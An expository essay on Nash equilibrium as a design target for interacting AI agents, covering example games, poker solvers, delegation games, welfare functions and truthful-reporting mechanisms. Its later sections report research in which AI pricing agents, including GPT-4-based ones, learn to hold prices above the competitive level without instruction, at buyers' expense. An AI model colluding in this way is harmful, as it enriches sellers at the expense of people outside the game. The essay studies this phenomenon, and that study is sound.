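# Nash equilibrium as a coordination target for multiple AI agents

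## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it means to aim AI agents at one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant in an interaction, such that no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash defined it in 1950 as part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out a theory of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Nash's definition extended to any number of players and any pattern of gains and losses. Holt and Roth (2004) write in *The Nash equilibrium* that before this concept, economists had no way to discuss how one kind of auction differs from another, and that they now mostly do so by working out the equilibria of the auction's rules.

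Nash equilibrium matters for AI because companies now deploy AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and these agents have begun to interact. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. When two agents serve different principals, no single designer controls both, and the best behaviour for one depends on what the other does. A designer who wants such agents to coordinate might look for a Nash equilibrium and aim for it. Whether that is sensible depends on some details of the concept, most of which a small example can show.

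### The reservoir game

Two water companies draw on the same reservoir, and each uses an AI agent to make its pumping decisions for the season. Each agent chooses either Restrain or Take without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists what agent A receives, followed by what agent B receives.

| | B: Restrain | B: Take |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A: Take** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

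This table is a complete game. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a number, called a payoff, for each combination of actions. Each player is assumed to maximise its own payoff, which need not equal the welfare of its principal. In the reservoir game, the payoff is what each company built its agent to pursue.

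A strategy is a full plan of action. In a game where all players move once, at the same time, it is simply a choice of action. In a longer game, it must specify what the player would do after every possible sequence of events. A strategy can also be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, as a tax inspector does when auditing randomly selected returns. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average payoff, weighted by those probabilities.

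A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. Suppose agent B chooses Restrain with probability *p*. Agent A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from Restrain and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, from Take. Take's expected payoff is higher by 3 − 2*p*, which is at least 1 because *p* is at most 1. Take is therefore A's best response to anything B might do, and because the game is symmetric, the same holds for B.

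A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In symbols, write *s*ᵢ\* for player *i*'s strategy, *s*₋ᵢ\* for everyone else's, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. The set *s*\* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*).

Both agents choosing Take is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to Restrain alone would fall from 3 to 0. Both choosing Restrain is not, since either agent could go from 4 to 5 by switching to Take. If one agent takes and the other restrains, the restrainer can go from 0 to 3 by switching. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because placing any probability on Restrain lowers an agent's expected payoff. The game's only equilibrium therefore leaves each agent with 3, when both could have had 4.

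A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. Both agents choosing Take meets this condition, even though each would gain 1 if they switched to Restrain together. The definition doesn't test for joint changes or compare outcomes by how good they are for the group.

### What Nash proved and what he left open

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing their actions at random with set probabilities. Nash (1950) proved this central result in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* and gave a second proof the following year. Without mixed strategies, rock-paper-scissors would have no equilibrium, because every fixed choice loses to another. Its only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one third.

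The second proof is short enough to follow in the reservoir game. It uses a rule that adjusts any set of strategies. For each player and each action, the rule calculates how much the player would gain by switching to that action while the others stay put, counting a loss as zero. It adds that gain to the action's probability, then rescales each player's probabilities so that they sum to one. If both agents start at Restrain, each would gain 1 by switching to Take, so the rule moves each to an even mixture of the two. At that mixture, each agent earns 3 on average but would earn 4 from Take, so the rule raises the probability of Take to three quarters. If both agents play Take, neither can gain by switching, so the rule leaves their strategies unchanged.

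Nash showed that the equilibria are exactly the points this rule leaves unmoved. Any continuous rule that maps a space of this shape into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and Nash used it to conclude that at least one equilibrium exists.

Nash did not show that a game has only one equilibrium. In another example from the same paper, two players each receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. This game has an equilibrium at each of the two matches and a third in which both players toss a coin. Nor did he show that equilibria are good, and the reservoir game proves that they need not be. Brouwer's theorem also gives no method for finding the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly happens to lead towards both players choosing Take in the reservoir game, but the proof does not guarantee that it will lead to an equilibrium in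 general, and finding one in large games can be very hard.

### Three standard games

Game theorists often use a few two-player games, each of which isolates one way individual incentives can diverge from joint interests.

The reservoir game is an instance of the most famous of them, the prisoner's dilemma. Its history is almost as old as Nash's definition. In January 1950, as Holt and Roth recount, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation to show that the equilibrium would not necessarily predict what people do. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story of two prisoners, each with an incentive to confess, who would both be better off if neither did. One of the examples in Nash's 1951 paper has the same structure, with harsher numbers:

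| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

Defect is the best response to either action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to it.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing.

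| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

These are the reservoir payoffs except that the 5 is now a 3, which makes the good outcome, both hunting stag, an equilibrium. A hunter who switches to hare while the other hunts stag now loses 1. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who doubts the other will hunt stag has reason to prefer hare. Two companies face a similar situation if their agents would work best on a shared protocol but each can fall back on an older one.

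Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

In this game, the worst result comes when neither driver swerves. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one goes straight and one swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 3/4, so they crash in one of sixteen meetings on average. Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor face a mild version of the same game.

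### Prediction, test and target

People who invoke Nash equilibrium may be doing any of three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A Nash equilibrium may be used to predict where players will end up, either because they are rational enough to work it out or because they adjust to one another until nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth report that people's behaviour quickly converges to equilibrium in some experimental games, while in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long they play. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people often cooperate a fair amount.

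People may also use Nash equilibrium to test whether an arrangement is stable. In what Holt and Roth describe as an announcement test, all the players announce their strategies at once, and the arrangement is stable if none of them wants to reconsider. The test is useful even where the equilibrium is a poor prediction of behavior. People do cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, but they find it hard to keep cooperating because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, as many later experiments have confirmed.

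An equilibrium can also be a design target. The designer chooses the behaviour they want and then makes it an equilibrium. Holt and Roth give the example of American hospitals, which in the 1940s were competing to hire medical students so early that they hired them well over a year before graduation. The lasting remedy was a central clearinghouse. Its current version, which Roth helped to design, makes it an equilibrium for applicants to list hospitals in their true order of preference. Holt and Roth contrast the clearinghouse with a reform of the market for clerks to American appellate judges, where similar competition had led judges to make offers two years ahead. That reform was a moratorium on early hiring, and Holt and Roth predicted that it would not be enough because each judge still had an incentive to hire before the others.

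The three uses give different answers in the reservoir game. As a prediction, the equilibrium in which both agents choose Take suggests that the reservoir will run low. As a test, it rules out any agreement to restrain that nothing enforces. As a target, it is a bad choice because nobody wants that outcome, and a designer who aims for whichever equilibrium the game happens to have will build agents that reliably drain the reservoir. It is more sensible to choose a good outcome and then make sure it is an equilibrium.

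The argument for the second part is that an agreement that is an equilibrium does not need a court or a regulator to enforce it, since each party does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. Suppose the two water companies promise each other restraint. Under the reservoir payoffs, an engineer who quietly updates one company's agent to Take improves its result from 4 to 5, so the promise holds only if somebody detects the change and punishes it. Under the stag hunt payoffs, the same update would lower the company's result by 1, and nobody would have to watch for it. This is an advantage when the agents belong to different operators, perhaps in different countries, and each operator can change its own agent at any time without telling the rest.

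A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by defecting alone, so two agents in a group of five might still gain by defecting together. The guarantee also assumes that the other agents keep to the agreement and that the payoffs in the model are the ones the agents act on. It hardly matters when a single organisation owns all the agents and can fix their behaviour outright, since no agent is then free to defect.

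### Why the target worked in poker

The best evidence that AI developers can benefit from aiming at an equilibrium comes from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe that developers built every superhuman AI system for games such as checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker by trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium, rather than by trying to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

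In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. They measured the strategy by its exploitability, which is how much less than the value of the game it earns when the opponent plays perfectly against it. Their threshold for calling the game essentially solved was a thousandth of a big blind (the standard stake) per hand. They chose that threshold because such an opponent could play 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years (about 61 million hands) and still have a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. For the version without fixed bets, Brown and Sandholm built the program Libratus, which, according to Carnegie Mellon University, decisively beat four professionals over a combined 120,000 hands.

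Two properties of zero-sum games explain this success. The first is the minimax guarantee. Each player has a strategy that secures a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does, and the equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that secure it. Von Neumann proved the underlying theorem in 1928, long before Nash, and lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) show that it also follows directly from Nash's result. In a fair game the value is zero, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, even without knowing anything about the opponent or assuming that the opponent is competent.

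The second property is that if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is also an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove this for two-player games of pure conflict. All equilibria of such a game give the first player the same payoff, *v*. The first player's strategy from one equilibrium guarantees it at least *v*, whatever the second player does. The second player's strategy from another equilibrium limits the first player to at most *v*. The first player therefore gets exactly *v*, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two laboratories could solve two-player poker separately and arrive at different solutions, and their programs would still be in equilibrium when they played each other.

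Both properties fail in the stag hunt. Stag belongs to the better equilibrium, but an agent that plays it is guaranteed nothing, since its payoff against Hare is 0. And if one agent takes its strategy from the stag equilibrium while the other takes its strategy from the hare equilibrium, their strategies do not form an equilibrium. The result can be worse in Chicken, where each agent can correctly compute an equilibrium in which it goes straight and the other swerves. If both then play their part, they collide.

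Brown and Sandholm make the same point with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly around the ring, and if each player independently picks one of these equilibria, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. When Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, they aimed to beat strong human players consistently instead of to reach an equilibrium, and Pluribus did beat them consistently.

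The reservoir game also differs from a zero-sum game in that its equilibrium gives each agent 1 less than they could both have had. The game has only one equilibrium, so agents cannot pick different ones, and Take guarantees an agent at least 3, but both would do better at another outcome. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another. Success in poker is therefore rather weak evidence of how agents will do when their interests partly overlap, as is usual for agents that work for different companies.

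### The dispute over equilibrium as a goal for learning

Researchers in multi-agent learning, the study of agents that learn while other agents are learning too, had run into this problem by the early 2000s. They often proposed a learning rule, let copies of it play one another, and proved that the copies converged to a Nash equilibrium. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007), Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected that nobody had explained why convergence was the right thing to prove. For a designer who wants an agent to earn a high reward among other agents, they wrote, "Convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself."

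One of their arguments is that a learner that heads straight for the equilibrium of a single round can miss the higher payoffs it could get by teaching its partner. In their example, the first player does better with Down than with Up whatever the second player does, and the second player's best response to Down is Left. This equilibrium gives the first player 2 and the second player 1. But if the game repeats and the first player keeps playing Up, an attentive second player will learn to respond with Right, and the two will then earn 3 and 2.

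Another argument is that equilibrium strategies miss chances to win more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player chooses at random and so can't do better than break even on average. Shoham and colleagues point out that nobody wins the world championships that way. The winner in Toronto in 2005, in a field of 495, said that he read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues add that a repeated game has too many possible strategies for players to be expected to survey them all, which makes equilibrium less useful both for predicting play and for advising players.

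Shoham and colleagues were more moderate than the slogan. They objected to equilibrium as a default, and thought it more instructive when a game was simpler and repeated for longer. They also distinguished five agendas that the field had conflated, two of which matter to designers of multiple agents. They saw little role for equilibrium analysis when one party controls all the agents, because the agents are not free to deviate. But they thought it legitimate to ask which learning rules are in equilibrium *with each other*, and noted that hardly anyone had studied this. The water companies face a similar question. Each company chooses a whole agent, including how it responds to events, and wants to know whether the other company would have reason to replace its agent.

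Replies in the same journal questioned the argument's scope more than its conclusion. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, held that the field covers more than game theory can usefully frame. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of the argument but judged the field's central concerns rather narrow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, still considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate learning target outside zero-sum games and a few similar cases.

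I think the critics are right about a single learner trying to do well for itself, and the poker results do not justify aiming for equilibrium in that case unless the game is zero-sum. Their arguments are weaker against a designer who wants an arrangement among separately owned agents to last, because if the arrangement is not an equilibrium, at least one owner has a reason to break it. Such a designer has to start with payoffs that track what people want, make the wanted outcome an equilibrium, and check what the agents must know about one another for it to hold. The designer then faces the practical problems of finding an equilibrium, getting every agent onto the same one, and testing whether real agents stay there.

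## Writing payoffs that track human welfare

A Nash equilibrium depends only on the payoffs the agents act on. If those payoffs differ from what the principals care about, the agents can settle into an equilibrium that serves none of the principals. In the reservoir game, a company might have built its agent to maximise this season's revenue, while its owners also care about next year's water level and keeping their licence.

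What an agent pursues can diverge from human welfare because the designer left something out of the payoff, or because training produced an agent that pursues something slightly different from what the designer wrote down. An agent may also reflect the objectives of developers, platform providers and advertisers alongside the user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

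Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, propose giving each player two payoff functions: an actual payoff to explain and predict what the player does, and a true payoff to judge how well the player fares. Work on AI agents that act for different people relies on the same distinction.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations where several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. A delegation game has two payoff tables over the same actions, one for the agents and one for the principals.

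In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving vehicles each carry a passenger and choose between route A, a motorway, and route B, a road along the beach. A vehicle receives a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. If both take the same route, congestion reduces each vehicle's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have their own preferences, as follows.

| Vehicle 1, vehicle 2 | Payoffs of the vehicles | Payoffs of the passengers |
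|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each vehicle does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. So in the only equilibrium, both take the motorway and their passengers get 2 and 3. If only vehicle 1 took the beach road, the passengers would get 4 and 6.

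The fault lies entirely with vehicle 1. If an engineer gave it passenger 1's payoffs and left vehicle 2 unchanged, vehicle 2 would still take A, vehicle 1 would respond with B because 4 is more than 2, and both passengers would get their best outcome. Passenger 2 loses 3 because of a flaw in the other vehicle, and cannot prevent this by improving their own.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control failures, in which an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, from cooperation failures, in which the agents do badly together even though each serves its own principal. The reservoir game is a pure cooperation failure if its payoffs match what the companies want, since both agents then do exactly what their companies asked and each company gets 3 instead of 4. Either failure can come from poor alignment (how similar the preferences are) or poor capability (how well the agents pursue them).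 Measuring alignment and capability separately for each kind of failure gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 0.24 for vehicle 1, 0.90 for vehicle 2 |
| Individual capability | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could have got against the others' play | 1 for both |
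| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of all the agents | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | The agents' welfare with their worst equilibrium and their best outcome | 0 |

To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put the agent's and the principal's payoffs on a common scale. In their experiments, they treat each player's payoffs as a vector, subtract the average over all outcomes, and divide by the magnitude of the result. Alignment is one minus half the distance between the two rescaled vectors, so identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0. The values in the table are based on this rescaling. The vehicles average 3 in their only equilibrium and could average 4 by splitting up. They achieve only 3, so their collective capability is 0.

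Any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so solving one problem does not ensure that the others are solved. For example, even with perfect control, where two agents share their principals' preferences exactly, the outcome can be poor. Suppose each agent gets 100 if both show restraint and 1 if both take, while an agent that takes when the other shows restraint gets 101 and leaves the other with 0. Both agents take, and each principal gets 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst conceivable payoffs. They also prove that this can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical, provided the game has enough actions.

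Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. For agents that always play best responses, it reduces to

*ŵ*\* − *ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σᵢ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*(1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀) + *R*.

The left side is the gap between the highest average payoff the *n* principals could have had and the average they get. The sum on the right is the control term, where IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *m̂*ᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The next term is for cooperation, where CC is collective capability, *w*\* is the agents' highest possible welfare, *w*₀ is their welfare in their worst equilibrium, and *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder *R* appears when that conversion rate differs between agents.

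To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, 25 at each setting, and varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging what agents could have achieved requires seeing outcomes that may never occur. The games were randomly generated payoff tables with one agent per principal, so the results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about deployed systems.

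Closing the gap between agents' payoffs and their principals' welfare can even leave the principals worse off. Tang and Xu take a prisoner's dilemma in which the true payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. They then add guilt of −1 for defecting, and each player acts on a mixture with weight *δ* on the true payoff and 1 − *δ* on the guilt. When *δ* is below 1/2, cooperating is better for a player whatever the other does. Two players below this threshold therefore get 3 each, while two players above it get 1 each. If only one player is below the threshold, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A designer may therefore deliberately give agents payoffs that differ from their principals' welfare to change the equilibrium, but still needs the true payoffs to judge the result.

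### Why payoffs of different people cannot simply be added

Suppose every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and the agents cooperate perfectly, so that they always maximise the sum of their own payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the outcome is then Pareto-optimal for the principals, which means that no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off. But the principals' total payoff is guaranteed to reach its maximum only if the agents' payoffs stand in the same proportion to one another as the principals' do.

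A payoff scale has no natural unit. In game theory, payoffs represent a person's choices, including choices between gambles, and multiplying all of a person's payoffs by 10, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the choices they describe. Adding different people's payoffs without a common scale therefore gives a meaningless number, just like adding one town's temperature in Celsius to another's in Fahrenheit.

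None of this matters for finding a Nash equilibrium, because the definition compares each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs. Multiplying company B's payoffs in the reservoir game by 100 leaves both agents choosing Take. It does matter when a designer asks which outcome is best for everyone, because answering that requires a welfare function. A welfare function is a rule that scores an outcome by combining the welfare of everyone it counts.

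The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed three things:

- Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough that the person acts as if maximising an average payoff weighted by probability.
- The social ranking of gambles is consistent in the same way.
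- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking is indifferent too.

It follows that the social score must be a weighted sum of the individual payoffs, plus a constant. The third assumption implies that the social score depends only on the individual payoffs. The other two imply that an even gamble between two outcomes scores halfway between them, both for each person and for society. Only weighted sums plus a constant preserve averages in this way. If the social ranking also favours whatever one person prefers and nobody opposes, every weight is positive.

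Philosophers and economists agree on the mathematics but dispute what it shows. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. If someone doubles Ben's utility numbers and halves his weight, the ranking stays the same, and his choices don't determine which pair of numbers is right. Harsanyi proposed choosing the weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, but that observer must already be able to compare one person's gains with another's.

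Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that the theorem isn't really about welfare, because its payoffs only summarise how people choose between gambles. A person's welfare might be, for instance, the square root of their payoff. A sum of payoffs would then not be a sum of welfare, and maximising it would allow more inequality than the word "utilitarian" suggests. John Broome, defending a version of Harsanyi's view, held that the way benefits trade off against risk is a sensible measure of how good they are.

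Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the second assumption. Suppose two people need the same indivisible dose of medicine, and it would be equally good for either to have it. A social ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's assumption must treat tossing a coin as no better than giving the medicine to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a chance.

If all three assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem seem right, a designer has a reason to use a weighted sum. The designer must still choose the weights, and a programmer who picks a convenient scale for each agent's payoff is choosing them, perhaps without noticing.

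### Sum, minimum and product

The choice of welfare function can change which outcome is best, even with two people and three outcomes. Suppose an arrangement can give Ana and Ben payoffs of (10, 1), (6, 4) or (4.5, 4.5), with Ana's listed first. One could maximise the sum of the two payoffs, the smaller payoff, or the product of the two. In the table, the best outcome by each rule is in bold.

| Ana, Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
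|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| 6, 4 | 10 | 4 | **24** |
| 4.5, 4.5 | 9 | **4.5** | 20.25 |

Each rule selects a different outcome. Now double Ben's units, which changes nothing about what he prefers.

| Ana, Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| 6, 8 | **14** | **6** | **48** |
| 4.5, 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

The sum and the minimum now both select the middle outcome, although the three options and the two people's preferences haven't changed. The product selects the same outcome as before, because doubling Ben's payoffs doubles every product and doesn't change their order.

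The product comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, which he published in the same year as his equilibrium. It multiplies the two people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would receive without an agreement. In the tables, that point is 0 for both, but changing it can change which outcome the rule selects. If Ana could secure 5 without an agreement, her gains in the first two outcomes would be 5 and 1, the products would be 5 and 4, and the rule would select (10, 1). The third outcome would leave her worse off than no agreement. A principal with a good fallback therefore gets more, which is realistic in a negotiation but hard to defend as a measure of welfare when the fallback comes from wealth or from the power to harm the other side.

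The product's insensitivity to units also has a drawback. If Ben really gains twice as much as the original numbers suggest, perhaps because he is ill and the arrangement concerns his treatment, the product cannot reflect this. The sum can, provided somebody is willing to compare his gains with Ana's. The minimum protects whoever is worst off, but it would rule out any gain to Ana, however large, if Ben was worse off than her and lost even a fraction of a point.

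A common compromise is to rescale each person's payoffs so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then add the payoffs together. In the example, this gives totals of 1, 1.13 and 1, so the middle outcome ranks highest. The method treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which is a judgement about people's lives that the rescaling makes easy to overlook.

The product and the minimum also rank Diamond's coin toss above giving the medicine to Ana outright, provided the designer applies them to average payoffs. If the medicine is worth 10, giving it to Ana has a product of 10 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin gives each person 5 on average, for a product of 25. Both rules can rank the coin toss higher only because they violate Harsanyi's second assumption. No available rule meets every reasonable requirement, and principals may disagree about which to use. That disagreement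 is a separate problem when their agents have to settle on one equilibrium.

### Getting principals to report truthfully

A designer who has chosen a welfare function still needs to find out what people want, and people may have reason to lie. Under the sum, Ben gets 1 if he reports honestly, but if he doubles his reported payoffs, the sum selects (6, 4) and he gets 4. This lie doesn't change the outcome under the product, but Ben could claim that he has an offer worth 3.5 elsewhere. The product would then select (4.5, 4.5), and he would get 4.5 instead of 4. AI agents that report for their principals have the same incentive if their payoff is the principal's gain.

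The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, from economics, is a partial solution that uses payments. Everyone reports how much money each outcome is worth to them. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else.

Suppose the numbers for Ana and Ben are amounts of money. If both are honest, the organiser picks (10, 1). Without Ana, Ben would get 4.5 instead of 1, so Ana pays the difference of 3.5 and keeps 6.5. Without Ben, Ana would still get 10, so Ben pays nothing and keeps 1. If Ben doubles his reports, the organiser picks (6, 4). Ana now gets 6 instead of 10, so Ben pays 4 for an outcome worth 4 to him and keeps nothing, which is 1 less than he keeps by being honest.

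The method works in general because, after the payment, each person's payoff equals their own true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount they can't influence. A person who reports honestly makes the organiser maximise that payoff. Honesty is therefore a best response whatever the others report, which is more than Nash equilibrium requires.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments have serious limits. They measure value by willingness to pay, so they weight a rich person's preferences more heavily than a poor person's. Ana's payment of 3.5 must also leave the group, because returning it to Ben would give him a reason to alter his reports. Finally, several people may gain by lying together, even though no one gains by lying alone, which is a worry if one company supplies agents to many of the participants.

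Payments of this kind can also require outside money when people are free to walk away. Suppose a seller values a water allocation at 5 and a buyer values it at 8. The buyer pays 5 and the seller receives 8, so someone else has to supply the missing 3. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, where either valuation might be the higher. They proved that no scheme can, at the same time, guarantee trade whenever the buyer values the item more, make honest reporting an equilibrium, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and do without outside money.

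The loss can be moderate. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible arrangement has the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, which realises about 84% of the available gains. Faster or more patient AI negotiators would not do better, because they still could not verify each other's reported valuations.

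### People the game leaves out

Even if every principal reports truthfully, the payoffs can miss harm to people who have no agent in the game. Suppose the two water companies supply the same town, and the agents' restraint means less water and higher bills. If both restrain, the companies gain 4 each and the households lose 5. If both take, the companies gain 3 each and the households lose nothing. Restraint raises the companies' total from 6 to 8, so it counts as cooperation if the welfare function includes only the companies. If the function also includes the households, restraint lowers the total from 6 to 3 and counts as collusion.

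Researchers have studied this problem most closely in software that sets prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which sellers competed repeatedly using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited period and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held under different costs, levels of demand and numbers of sellers. The high prices benefited sellers at buyers' expense, and they were stable because any seller that undercut the others would be punished.

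These programs were simple learners that needed long training in the market itself. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) tested whether general-purpose language models would behave similarly without such training. Two GPT-4-based agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds, each seeing recent prices and profits and its own notes from earlier rounds. The researchers told the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents still reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, so a seller could affect how much buyers pay through wording that looks harmless. GPT-4 is now an old model and the simulated market was small, but the experiment shows that agents can arrive at high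 prices without being told to.

In real markets, some sellers will probably keep setting prices by hand. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) used a purely mathematical model to study how this affects collusion. In each of many rounds, *N* sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. The AI agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which can keep the price at 1. A human then replaces one agent and plays a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same opponents.

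If the human replaces a seller whose profit is at or below the median, the price falls to the order of (1 + ln *N*)/*N*. Collina and colleagues note that the formula is exact for the seller with the lowest profit, which gives a price of about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. The sellers' profits sum to at most 1, so a seller at or below the median earns at most 2/*N*. In an equilibrium, that seller could not have earned more by switching to a no-regret strategy, so the human earns little too. A no-regret seller can earn little only if prices are low, because otherwise it would have found a profitable price that undercut the others.

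With several humans, the price falls faster. If *M* sellers play no-regret strategies, it is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whatever the other sellers do. This bound is about 0.74 for two humans, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

Buyers shouldn't rely on this protection. Collina and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which the human replaces the most profitable seller and the price stays near 1. They show that the price can stay near 1 with any number of sellers if the AI agents can notice the human and settle into a new equilibrium in response. Agents that read the market history and revise their plans, as the language models in Fish and her colleagues' experiment did, resemble these agents more than agents with fixed strategies. The model also assumes identical goods and customers who always buy the cheapest.

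The obvious remedy is to include buyers in the welfare function that a designer or regulator uses to judge an equilibrium. Getting the sellers' agents to optimize for that function is harder, because each seller profits from an agent that ignores it.

### When nobody can specify welfare in full

All of these methods need someone to write down how good each outcome is. For most tasks nobody can do this completely, and a partial description can mislead. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) replaces payoffs with a score for how well play promotes a chosen value, and defines equilibrium in terms of that score. In its example, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with equality of wealth as the value, any two agents that cooperate with the same fixed probability are in equilibrium. This includes two agents that never cooperate, who are equal but earn 3 per round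 when they could have earned 6.

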